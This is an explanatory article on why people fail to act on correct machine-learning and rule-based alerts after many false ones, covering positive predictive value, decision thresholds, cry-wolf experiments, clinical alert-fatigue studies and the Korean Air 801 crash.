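# Failure to act on machine-learning alerts that users have learned to distrust

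## What it means to ignore a correct alert

A machine-learning alert is a message that a computer sends when a model trained on past records calculates that a person may need to act. Hospitals use these alerts to find patients who are about to get worse, banks to find suspicious payments, and network operators to find intrusions. An alert prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. People who have received many false alerts from a system often respond less to all its alerts, including the correct ones, so harm can occur even after a correct, timely warning. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, and much of it concerns older software that uses fixed rules instead of a trained model.

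In a hypothetical case, a 71-year-old man is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. By 2 a.m. his pulse and breathing rate have gradually risen, and the hospital's model for predicting patient deterioration sends an alert to his nurse's phone. It is her seventh alert of the shift. She went to the bedside for each of the first six and found all six patients asleep and well. This time she reads the name, taps "dismiss" and continues the medication round. At 5 a.m. a colleague finds the man confused, with very low blood pressure from an infection, and he goes to intensive care.

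This outcome is a failure to act, which means that a true alert reached the user, who then did nothing or acted too late. If the nurse's phone battery had been dead, the alert would not have reached her and the fault would lie with delivery. The likely cause here is undertrust, which means trusting a system less than its performance warrants. "Failure" refers to the patient's care and is not a judgement of the nurse, who had six recent reasons for what she did.

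### From a risk score to an alert

A deterioration model uses a patient's pulse, blood pressure, laboratory results and similar data to calculate a score, such as a 12% chance of intensive care within a day. The hospital chooses a threshold, and the software sends an alert when a patient's score reaches it. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* lists recommended thresholds for some common scores: 60 or more on the Epic Deterioration Index, a model fitted to patient records, and 7 or more on the National Early Warning Score, a points system that doesn't use machine learning. Lowering the threshold catches more of the patients who will deteriorate but also produces more alerts about patients who won't.

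An alert is true if the condition it reports is present and needs action, and false if the condition is absent, perhaps because a sensor slipped or the model misjudged the patient. A nonactionable alert reports a condition that is present but needs no action from the person who receives it. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* gives a brief dip in blood oxygen as an example. An alert about a patient whose doctor is already at the bedside would be another. "Nuisance alert" covers both false and nonactionable alerts, although some writers use the term more narrowly. OpenAnesthesia's *clinical alarms and alarm fatigue*, for example, reports a scheme that separates nuisance alarms from false ones.

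Nonactionable alerts are easy to overlook in research. *Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a literature review, found that most projects to reduce alarms dealt only with technically false ones. Yet fewer than 23% of intensive-care alarms from bedside monitors call for an intervention, according to Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025) in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets That Enhances Alarms*. These monitors mostly compare a measurement with a set limit and use no machine learning. A nurse who finds nothing to do at the bedside has wasted a trip even if the reading was accurate.

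### Why a good model can send mostly false alerts

Three percentages describe how accurate alerts are. Sensitivity is the share of real cases for which the system alerts. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition for whom it does not alert. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct. Nurses experience PPV rather than the other two because the system shows them only its alerts.

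*Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* (Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues, 2015) gives a deterioration rate of about 0.02 per patient-day. At that rate, about 20 of 1,000 patients on general wards deteriorate in one day. This example assumes that the model has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and that all 20 patients need action from whoever receives the alert.

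| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient is deteriorating | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Patient is not deteriorating | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 114 | 886 | 1,000 |

The model flags 16 of the 20 deteriorating patients and raises no alert for 90% of the others. Still, 98 of its 114 alerts are false, so its PPV is 16/114, or 14%. A nurse who answers every alert finds one deteriorating patient in about seven visits. This PPV is typical for this kind of system. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* notes that earlier work on warning scores aimed for a PPV between 10% and 20%.

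The cause is the rarity of the condition. A small error rate applied to 980 people yields more alerts than a high success rate applied to 20. The general formula, in which prevalence means the share of patients who have the condition, is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

If 100 of the 1,000 patients were deteriorating instead of 20, the same model would send 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, and its PPV would rise to 47%. Better models help, but rarity limits their PPV too. Romero-Brufau and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 2%, a score with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have a PPV of about two-thirds, and that a drop in specificity to 96% would halve it. They also describe an 18-year-old blood donor who tested positive for HIV. The test was almost perfectly sensitive and 99.5% specific, but infection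 was so rare among women like her that her chance of having the virus was only around 4%.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the hospital in the example raised it, sensitivity might fall to 60% and specificity rise to 95%. The model would then send 12 true alerts and 49 false ones. The PPV would rise to 20% and the false alerts would halve, but the model would miss eight deteriorating patients instead of four.

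The C-statistic, a popular summary of accuracy, does not reflect this trade-off. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a patient who will deteriorate than to one who will not, and it takes no account of how rare deterioration is. Romero-Brufau and colleagues compare two sample scores. The one with the better C-statistic, 0.93, would send 16 alerts a day per 100 patients at a threshold that catches 85% of cases, and about one in nine would be true. The other, with a C-statistic of 0.88, would catch 70% of cases with six alerts a day, about one in three of them true. A hospital that chose between them by C-statistic alone would get the system more likely to wear out its staff.

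The 14% may also overstate how useful the alerts are to nurses. Romero-Brufau and colleagues count an alert as useful if the patient deteriorates within a set number of hours, regardless of what the staff already know. If doctors were already treating four of the 16 patients, and those alerts gave the nurse nothing new to do, only 12 of the 114 alerts would be useful to her.

### Four outcomes of an alert

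An alert can be right or wrong for the patient, and the user can act on it or not.

| | User acts | User does not act |
|---|---|---|
| True alert | Successful alert | Failure to act |
| Nuisance alert | Unneeded action; possible overtrust | Justified dismissal |

Overtrust, which means trusting a system more than its performance warrants, belongs in the lower left cell. The nurse who walked to six sleeping patients was also in that cell, but she did nothing wrong, because she checked the patients and left when she found nothing. The worrying case is a clinician who starts treatment because of a wrong alert without examining the patient. Failure to act belongs in the opposite corner. A remedy for either problem can worsen the other, since staff who learn to question every alert will question some true ones.

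A justified dismissal is not a failure, and it can be by far the most common outcome. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, reviewed the records behind 382 medication alerts in a Seoul emergency department. The alerts came from a rule-based system, not machine learning. Physicians rightly dismissed 340 alerts, wrongly dismissed 15 and rightly followed 13. In eight cases they responded wrongly to an alert that did not suit the patient, and the reviewers could not judge the remaining six.

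An override is a user's recorded dismissal of an alert or, in this study, an order that the physician left unchanged or soon entered again. Physicians overrode 93% of the alerts, and 340 of those 355 overrides were correct. The alarming figure is that physicians wrongly overrode 15 of the 28 clinically appropriate alerts, just over half. Both figures need some caution because Park and colleagues deliberately chose alerts that physicians often overrode, and the reviewers reached only fair agreement on whether a response was appropriate.

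Research on AI advice has its own terms for these cases. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. They distinguish reliance, which is observable behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. A person may have to rely on a system she does not much trust. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses the term "incorrect self-reliance" for keeping a wrong initial decision after receiving correct advice. That definition suits a laboratory task in which people answer before they see the advice. It fits a night ward less well, because the nurse had no opinion about the man before her phone buzzed.

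In 1997, writing about automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse". They named false alarms as a common cause of disuse and traced many of them to designers who balanced false alarms against missed events without considering how rare the event was. The example of the 1,000 patients shows the same problem, which researchers had recognised long before hospitals ran machine-learning models on their wards.

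### Undertrust and other reasons for not acting

Whether the nurse's trust was too low depends on how much trust a 14% PPV warrants. A PPV below 50% would be unacceptable for most diagnostic tests, but Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that a warning score can be useful with a lower one, because the response is a brief assessment and the missed event may be a death. On that reasoning, seven short visits to find one deteriorating patient are worth making. If six wasted visits have convinced the nurse that the alerts are never right, she undertrusts the system. If she correctly believes that one in seven is true and still stays with her medication round, the problem is how she weighs her time, and telling her more about the model's accuracy will not change that.

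This kind of undertrust comes from experience with a particular system. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) describes the process as "crying wolf", in which frequent false alarms reduce staff's confidence until they ignore a real one. The review mostly concerns patient monitors, but experiments outside hospitals have also tested how false alerts change responses.

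Hospitals usually discuss this problem as alert fatigue, a broader term for responding less to alerts after repeated exposure, whatever the cause. Official definitions differ on the cause. PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes busy clinicians who become desensitised to safety alerts and then ignore them or respond badly. It attributes this mainly to the number of alerts, citing 66 intensive-care beds whose monitors produced more than two million in a month, and adds that clinicians should ignore most alerts from drug-ordering software. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in artificial intelligence (AI)-assisted clinical reasoning*, written for the British health service, deals specifically with AI and ties alert fatigue to a "history or perception of too many incorrect cases". The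 British definition is close to learned undertrust, while the American one also covers people who are overwhelmed by the number of alerts.

Several other causes of inaction, such as not noticing an alert, look the same as distrust in a log of unanswered alerts. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia, mainly about medication warnings and care reminders, which usually run on fixed rules. Some doctors missed alerts, most often passive ones shown as an icon or a flag on the screen. Others saw an alert, recognised its type and cancelled it by habit; one said, "I just know that this is not relevant to me." A more conspicuous design might help the doctors who missed alerts, but it would do little for those who cancelled them, or for the nurse, who read hers. The distinction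 isn't always clear, since one doctor who overlooked alerts also called them "part of the furniture" and may have stopped noticing them after long exposure.

Another explanation is lack of time, since a person may believe an alert but be too busy to answer it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied the records of 112 primary-care clinicians, who received over a million care reminders and some 326,000 drug alerts from software that did not use machine learning. Clinicians who saw more patients were no less likely to accept alerts. Acceptance of reminders fell by 30% for each additional reminder per visit, and fell further when more of them were repeats about the same patient. This is evidence against general busyness as the main explanation in those clinics, but it cannot rule out time pressure at a given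 moment, because the workload measures were yearly totals.

The third possibility is a dislike of algorithms as such. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) introduced the term "algorithm aversion" and showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. Aversion in this sense grows out of experience, and it may well make users learn undertrust faster. Later researchers widened the term. According to bidt's *algorithm aversion*, it now covers any bias against an algorithm compared with a human, including among people who have never seen the algorithm perform.

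This wider aversion may have affected endoscopists who used an AI system to help judge images of Barrett's esophagus, a condition of the gullet. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* reports that they disregarded the system's correct indications in nearly 16% of cases. It suggests aversion and a preference for personal expertise as possible reasons, not a history of false alerts. Reducing false alerts would not by itself win over a doctor who distrusted the system before its first alert. The two causes can also combine. Health Education England lists "aversion bias" separately from alert fatigue but names it as a possible cause of alert fatigue.

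## How false alerts teach people to ignore true ones

Some doctors distrust an algorithm before its first alert, but the nurse on the surgical ward answered six alerts before she dismissed one. To decide, she estimated how likely the alert was to be true and judged whether that chance justified leaving the medication round. False alerts lower the estimate, and simple arithmetic shows when a lower estimate leads to a mistake.

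### When acting pays

Let p be the probability, in the user's opinion, that an alert is true. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true alert instead of ignoring it, and C the cost of acting on a false one. Acting brings B with probability p and costs C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays if pB is greater than (1 − p)C. That is the same as:

p > C ÷ (B + C)

Suppose the benefit of reaching a deteriorating patient three hours early is nine times the harm of a wasted visit. The threshold is then 1 ÷ (9 + 1), or 10%, and the nurse should answer any alert with a higher chance than that of being true. The model in the example of 1,000 patients has a PPV of 14%, so the nurse should answer its alerts. If the benefit were only five times the harm, the threshold would be 17%, and the nurse should not answer them.

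The threshold can change within a shift. When two colleagues are off sick, a wasted visit may do twice as much harm, which raises the threshold from 10% to 2 ÷ (9 + 2), or 18%. A nurse who knows that the PPV is 14% would then be right to stay with her other patients. The threshold also depends on the action being considered. Checking on a patient takes a few minutes, while unnecessary treatment can do harm, so an alert may justify a check but not treatment. If a doctor is already treating the patient, B is close to zero and even a perfectly accurate alert does not justify a visit.

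### How experience changes the estimate

Hospital staff rarely know a system's PPV, so they have to infer it from the alerts they receive. A simple model of this learning starts with a user who has no idea of the PPV and considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely, an assumption that statisticians call a uniform prior. After the user has seen t true alerts and f false ones, Bayes' rule gives this estimate of the chance that the next alert is true:

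(t + 1) ÷ (t + f + 2)

Before any alerts, the estimate is 1/2. After the nurse's six false alerts it is 1/8, or 12.5%, which is close to the real 14%, so she did not yet have good grounds to think the system worthless. After one true alert and 24 false ones, the estimate is 2/27, or about 7%, half the real figure.

Some users will see very few true alerts through bad luck alone. With a PPV of 14%, a nurse has about a 12% chance of seeing no more than one true alert among her first 25. In a team of 30, that would happen to three or four nurses, who would underestimate the system even though they reasoned correctly from what they saw. The error can last because a nurse who stops answering alerts no longer finds out which ones were true, unless somebody tells her what happened to the patients. Her estimate may therefore stay low after the hospital has improved the model.

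Nobody does this calculation at 2 a.m., and people may give more weight to recent or upsetting events than the formula does. Its use is to show how much distrust the evidence justifies. With a threshold of 10%, a user who ignores alerts could be in any of three situations:

| Situation | Real PPV | User's estimate | Is it a mistake to ignore the alerts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estimate is too low | 14% | 7% | Yes |
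| The average is right but the alerts vary | 8% | 8% | Only for the most probable alerts |
| The alerts are poor | 2% | 2% | No |

Users undertrust alerts only if they underestimate how likely the alerts are to be true. Suppose that five of every 100 alerts have a 60% chance of being true and the other 95 have a chance of about 5%. A user who believes that about 8% of alerts are true is right on average, but ignoring them all means missing about three true alerts from the five that were worth answering. A model that calculates a score for each patient may have the information to separate those five from the rest, but the user can't use it if every alert looks the same. Where the alerts are poor, users who ignore them will still miss an occasional true one, and that is a failure to act. But the cause is the quality of the alerts, and persuading staff to respond would do more harm than good.

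### What people do when many alarms are false

Laboratory experiments can test this account because the experimenter knows which alarms are true and controls how many are false. In the experiments described here, researchers programmed the errors of a simulated warning system and watched how people responded. None of these experiments used machine learning.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, link the cry-wolf effect to Breznitz (1984) and summarise two later experiments that measured it. Getty and colleagues found in 1995 that people mostly responded quickly when at least 39% of alarms were true, but slowly when only 25% were. In the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested conditions in which 25%, 50% or 75% of alarms were true. Most participants responded to roughly the same share of alarms as were true, which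 is called probability matching. Only about 10% answered every alarm at 75% or none at 25%.

Probability matching is a poor strategy if the user cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of alarms are true and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a person who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time, while someone who answers a random quarter is right 62.5% of the time. The habit is worse where a missed event does far more harm than an unnecessary check. In the ward example, a nurse who answered a random 14% of alerts to match the PPV would answer about two of the 16 true ones.

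Manzey and colleagues tested a wider range of PPVs in a simulated chemical plant. In their first experiment, 56 students did mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked containers of product. A red light flagged a container as faulty, and the student could send it for rework or let it pass. The system detected 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers changed only how common faults were, which gave the same detector PPVs of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. Students earned two points for a correct decision and lost two for a wrong one, so sending a flagged container for rework was the better choice only when the PPV was above 50%.

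The students first practised on 100 containers, and a buzzer sounded after each wrong decision. Their estimates of the system's accuracy were then usually close to the truth, which suggests that people learn a PPV well when they get immediate feedback on every decision. The researchers told them the real figures before the main experiment, so ignorance of the PPV cannot explain the results.

In the second half of the experiment, students whose alarms had a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of alarms that are true) of 10% answered about 16% of them, while those with PPVs of 70% or 90% answered almost all. Strategies varied among the 35 students whose PPV was 50% or lower. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of alarms, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered nearly every one. The students who answered only some alarms responded slightly more often than probability matching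 (answering alarms at the rate they are true) would predict, for example 20% of the time when the PPV was 10%.

Students who ignored almost all alarms at a PPV of 10% or 30% were making the best choice under the experiment's rules, even though their behaviour resembles undertrust. They had no way to check an alarm, and ignoring alarms gave them more time for the arithmetic, which groups with low PPVs did better. This limits what the cry-wolf experiments can show about hospitals. The experiments support Parasuraman and Riley's view that false alarms lead to disuse, though that disuse may be justified.

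A clinician can usually check an alert by looking at the patient or the record. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let participants make similar checks, which took time away from their other task, and the cry-wolf effect became much smaller. Making the check more laborious did not change this result, but adding another task affected how people responded. Participants seem to have been willing to investigate doubtful alarms when they had the capacity, which a nurse with a full medication round may lack.

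### False alerts compared with misses

Meyer, a researcher on warnings, distinguished two ways people depend on a warning system: compliance, which is acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, which is neither acting nor checking when it gives none. In theory, false alerts should reduce compliance and missed events should reduce reliance. A nurse who has seen many false alerts would be less likely to respond to the next alert, while a nurse whose system has missed several sick patients would more often check patients it had not flagged.

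Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this separation with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a hard-to-read gauge, and had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no help, another had a perfect automatic aid, and two more had aids that were correct in 60% of trials. Over 80 trials, 40 of them with a real failure, one of these imperfect aids detected every failure but gave 32 false alerts, while the other missed 32 failures but gave no false alerts.

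In this experiment, false alerts mainly delayed responses to true alerts rather than causing people to ignore them. Students whose aid gave false alerts took an average of 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alert, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with a perfect aid and 0.37 seconds for those whose aid missed failures. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds. The false-alert group agreed with 93% of true alerts, against 100% in the group whose aid missed failures, and accepted only 35% of false ones. Dixon and colleagues conclude that these students were checking the gauge before they answered. A check that takes a second in the laboratory can take much longer on a hospital ward, where a nurse may have to finish with one patient before walking to another.

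Compliance and reliance were not fully separate. Missed failures did not reduce compliance, but students who received many false alerts also did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect aid, even while the system was silent, apparently because they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. A possible reason is that false alerts are easier to notice than misses, so they may damage a user's opinion of the whole system.

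The evidence for the report's broader conclusion, that false alerts do more damage than misses, is mixed. Participants were clearly worse at detecting failures with the aid that gave false alerts. Their joystick errors were also higher, but that difference was not statistically significant, and each group had only about eight people. Manzey and colleagues list later experiments for and against the idea that false alerts affect reliance as well as compliance.

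### A contrary result from air traffic control

Professionals do not always respond to false alerts as students do. American control centres that handle aircraft between airports use a system called Conflict Alert, which warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close. *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), explains that the system projects each aircraft's current speed and heading two to three minutes ahead, so it is not a machine-learning system.

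Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts. They recorded whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed course and how long the change took. They found that 47% of the alerts were false, and the rate varied between centres. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or answer them later, so the study found no sign of the cry-wolf effect. These centres also did not have more cases of aircraft coming too close.

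One explanation follows from the threshold formula. About 53% of the alerts were true and a collision could kill hundreds of people, so even at the centre with the highest false-alert rate, an alert deserved attention unless almost all of that centre's alerts were false. Controllers could also see the traffic themselves, and Wickens and colleagues found that they often acted before the alert came, so many of these responses did not depend on trust in the alert. A nurse who gets a phone alert about a patient in another room has much less information besides the alert. The comparison between centres is also observational, and centres with more false alerts may have differed in other ways.

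The result shows that a large share of false alerts does not always cause people to neglect true ones, but it gives little reassurance about systems that are almost always wrong. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness (2024)* describes a system in West Africa that produced 315 conflict alerts in 11 months, of which experts judged 313 to be false. At that rate, responding to every alert is worthwhile only if the benefit of answering a true one is more than 156 times the burden of answering a false one. Glancing at the radar screen might meet that test, but ordering an aircraft to change course each time might not.

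### Overload and desensitisation in clinics

Laboratory studies last hours, but clinicians see the same alerts for years. Two explanations of alert fatigue lead to different predictions about how clinicians' responses change over that time. If the cause is cognitive overload, people receive more information than they can sort, so they respond less as alerts become more numerous or less informative. If the cause is desensitisation, repeated exposure to an alert weakens the response, so people should respond to it most when it is new.

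Ancker and colleagues compared the two in records of rule-based alerts in primary care. They counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug alerts were repeats of an alert the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance of reminders fell by 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of repeats. The researchers used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not review more than a million alerts by hand.

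Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by tracking six new reminders from the time the reminders were introduced. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu-vaccination reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The other five showed no steady decline. But six reminders are a small sample, and they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

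Learned distrust differs from both explanations, but it fits Ancker and colleagues' results fairly well. People who learn from experience should respond less to an alert that keeps proving useless, but they have no reason to respond less to a familiar alert that remains useful. Another pattern in the data is consistent with learned distrust. When a clinician overrode the first instance of a reminder, later repeats for that patient were overridden 88% of the time, compared with 52% when the clinician had accepted the first. For drug alerts the figures were 99.9% and 58%. This does not prove that anyone had lost trust, because the original reason for dismissing an alert may have remained valid.

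Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so any further fall in acceptance would have been hard to detect. Nurse practitioners were still about four times as likely as physicians to accept one. Experience with false alerts does not easily explain this difference, because both groups used the same software. Ancker and colleagues suggest that nurse practitioners may be more willing to accept advice about drugs because they have less training in pharmacology.

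### What clinicians say about losing trust

Interviews can reveal reasons for overrides that logs leave out. Junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed in Australia said they had read alerts carefully at first, and some had felt anxious about them, before dismissing them became a habit. Making a mistake could restore their attention, but only temporarily. One doctor said that when nothing had gone wrong for a long time, "after a while, you desensitize yourself again". This sounds like the desensitisation that Ancker and colleagues failed to find. It also fits the learning model, in which one memorable true alert raises the estimate and a long series of useless ones lowers it again.

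The more senior doctors in the study often said they had less alert fatigue than when they were junior, because they could judge an alert with less effort. Some participants remained careful because they knew about alert fatigue.

For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 clinicians in Boston who received pop-up alerts and seven people who helped to manage them. The study was not specifically about machine learning. Clinicians often described alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, as unhelpful. One said of the hospital's sepsis flag, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." But clinicians also accepted that an alert for a dangerous condition should miss few cases, even if it was often wrong. Another said, "For things that are more serious, having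 false positives is tolerable." This agrees with the threshold formula, in which a greater benefit from catching a case lowers the PPV needed to justify a response.

The managers had a different view of the balance between too many alerts and too few. One member of a committee that approves alerts said that patient-safety staff tended to think "over alerting is better than under alerting". The information-systems employee considered an alert very good if users accepted it even 20% of the time. Each new alert may look worthwhile to the committee that approves it, but clinicians have to deal with all of them together. The sample was small and partly self-selected. Of about 444 clinicians who received the general invitation, four agreed to take part, and the researchers found the other 11 through colleagues' suggestions.

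*Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a March 2022 survey of 92 trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital. The hospital's sepsis alert used fixed criteria, not a trained model, and appeared whenever a doctor opened the chart of a patient who met them. Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, 62 found it unhelpful. Among 67 trainees asked why they were dissatisfied with the alert or its accompanying treatment tool, three-quarters said that the alert appeared for patients who did not have sepsis. In addition, 69% said that it appeared for patients already receiving treatment, a complaint that better detection of sepsis would not reduce.

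Of those 67 trainees, 59 supported a plan to switch the alert off for a time. Even so, 50 of the 92 respondents thought a well-designed sepsis tool could improve care. Only 14% of invited trainees answered the survey, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to respond. Neither the survey nor the Boston interviews measured how often anyone ignored a true alert.

There is less direct evidence about machine learning. *Problems and Barriers Related to the Use of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Giebel, Raszke and colleagues, 2025) reports on 15 interviews in Germany with experts, including developers, researchers and representatives of doctors, carers and patients. It identifies "errors and false alarms" as one problem area. A developer described the trade-off between false alerts and missed cases. The experts also worried that users could not understand how a complex model had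 reached its result, which would make it harder to judge whether to believe a particular alert. These were opinions about AI-based systems in general, not observations of staff who had lost trust in one.

### Is there a tolerable rate of false alerts?

Designers would find it useful to know how many false alerts people can tolerate. The best-known figure comes from a 2007 review of 16 studies by Wickens and Dixon, who compared people working with an imperfect automatic aid to people working without one. On average, an aid helped if its reliability was above about 70% and did harm if it was below, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. The review defines reliability as the share of all cases that the aid classifies correctly:

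Reliability = (true alerts + correct silences) ÷ all cases

*The Deeper Causes Behind Alert Fatigue in Automated Systems*, a presentation from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology by Thomas, Kim and colleagues, says that a nuisance rate of about 10% can measurably reduce human performance, and that a rate above roughly 10% to 30% is often worse than having no alerts. The slide cites Wickens and Dixon, and the 30% looks like 100% minus their 70%. But the presentation's nuisance rate is a share of alerts, whereas Wickens and Dixon's error rate is a share of all cases, including the many in which the system correctly gives no alert.

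The difference is large when the condition is rare. In the ward example, the model classifies 16 deteriorating patients and 882 others correctly, so its reliability is 898/1,000, or 90%, which is above the 70% limit. Yet 98 of its 114 alerts (86%) are false, well over the 30% limit. A model that never sent an alert would have a reliability of 98% on the same ward but would miss every deteriorating patient.

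Reliability also depends on which cases without an alert the analyst counts. Rein and colleagues assessed software that predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. The software met the reliability limit if they counted every pair of aircraft in their data for which it had correctly given no alert, and failed if they counted none of those pairs. In the ward example, leaving out the cases where the system correctly gave no alert would lower reliability from 90% to 14%, even though the alerts would be the same.

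Their report also re-examined the 70% figure by measuring the size of each effect in 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Aids began to help at 65%, close to the earlier result, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. All the harmful effects came from two studies by the same research group. Without those studies, the data would contain no point at which aids turned from helpful to harmful.

Rein and colleagues found no statistically reliable relationship between PPV and whether an aid helped. Some of their comparisons contradict a general limit of 30% on false alerts. In this selection, a positive effect means that people did better with the aid than without it, measured in standard deviations:

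| Task | Reliability | Share of alerts that were false | Effect of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual search | 75% | 77% | +1.0 and +1.8 |
| Baggage screening | 78% | 53% | +0.6 to +2.5 |
| Driving | 71% | 44% | +1.1 |
| Joystick and gauge (Dixon and colleagues) | 60% | 44% | −2.2 and −2.4 |

The driving and joystick experiments had the same share of false alerts but opposite results. One difference is that the drivers had a single task, while Dixon and colleagues' students had two. These results measure overall performance, usually in short experiments, and do not show how often staff would answer true alerts after a year with the same system. They show that neither 10% nor 30% works as a general limit on the share of false alerts. The threshold formula gives a reason to expect this, because the tolerable share depends on how much harm a missed event and a wasted response do in each setting.

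Thomas and colleagues apply their limits to rule-based alerts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs and report a nuisance rate of 85% to 92%. Those figures match the department's override rates, which include informational messages whose only button is "OK". An override rate cannot be used as a nuisance rate, because it also includes true alerts that staff wrongly ignored, as some physicians did in the Seoul emergency department.

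## Recognising the failure in past accidents

After an accident, investigators may find in a log that a system sent a correct alert and nobody acted on it. Users may have stopped believing the system, but other causes of inaction look the same in a log. Investigators can distinguish these causes by asking a fixed set of questions.

### Six questions for an investigator

| Question | Useful evidence | What the answer may point to |
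|---|---|---|
| Did the system send a correct alert in time? | System log; the data available at that moment | If not, a missed case or a technical fault |
| Did the alert reach the person? | Delivery records; staff rota | If not, a delivery problem such as a dead phone battery |
| Did the person notice it? | Records of opening the alert; number of other alerts at the time | If not, poor display or overload |
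| Did the person believe it? | Messages and remarks from the time; responses to earlier alerts | If not, possibly learned distrust |
| Could the person act? | Staffing; authority; time remaining | If not, a lack of means |
| Had someone already switched off the alert, or an automatic response to it? | Settings and change records | If so, an earlier decision by a person or an organisation |

An investigator who asks whether users believed an alert before establishing that they noticed it is likely to attribute too many failures to distrust, because users cannot disbelieve an alert they never noticed.

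If someone didn't believe an alert, an investigator still has to find out why. People may reject an alert because it conflicts with what they can see, because a colleague has reassured them or because they dislike algorithms. Their disbelief is learned distrust only if it grew out of earlier false alerts. To establish that, the investigator needs the person's history with the system and some evidence of what they thought at the time. What people say afterwards is weaker evidence, because they know how the case ended and may be facing discipline.

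In the hypothetical ward case, the phone's records would show that the nurse opened the alert and dismissed it, but only she could say whether she disbelieved it or put the medication round first.

Four accidents from aviation, oil refining, retail and medicine show how much the answers can differ. None of them is an established machine-learning case.

### Korean Air 801: no alert to disbelieve

At 1:42 a.m. on 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 approaching Guam flew into high ground about three miles from the airport. The crash killed 228 of the 254 people on board, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Accident Report* (2000). Air traffic control had a minimum safe altitude warning system, which alerts controllers when an aircraft is dangerously low. The system uses fixed altitude limits, not a trained model.

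The investigator can stop asking questions almost at once, because the system was not working as intended that night. In a letter about the accident, the NTSB lists the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) "intentional inhibition" of the system as a contributing factor, along with the agency's failure to manage it adequately. Inhibiting a warning system means setting it not to give its warnings, so a controller would have no warning to disbelieve.

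Distrust may still have played a part earlier, when somebody decided to inhibit the system. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the agency's own account of the accident, gives the reason as "reliability concerns". FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, attributes the decision more specifically to nuisance alerts. It also reports that controllers had turned off the system's audible alarm, whereas the NTSB holds the FAA responsible for inhibiting the system. If only the sound was off, a warning might still have appeared on a screen, and an investigator would need to find out whether anyone noticed it. The NTSB carried out the investigation, so its version deserves more weight.

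Whoever inhibited the system, the decision differed from a controller ignoring an alert because it affected every later flight, including those handled by controllers who might have trusted the system. It also removed the evidence that could have shown the decision to be wrong. A dismissed alert leaves a record that can be checked later, whereas an inhibited system produces no alerts to compare with the flights that came too low.

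Inhibiting a system that gives many nuisance alerts is sometimes reasonable, since they distract controllers from other traffic. But, as with the American conflict alerts, so many lives are at stake that ignoring every alert would make sense only if almost all of them were wrong. Repairing the system would have been better than either choice, which is consistent with the NTSB's criticism of how the FAA managed it.

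The warning system was a last defence, not the main cause of the crash. The NTSB found that the captain had not properly briefed or flown the approach and that the other two crew members had not monitored him effectively. It also cited the captain's fatigue and the airline's training. The part of the landing system that guides an aircraft's descent was out of service, and FlightGlobal reports that the pilots were confused about its status.

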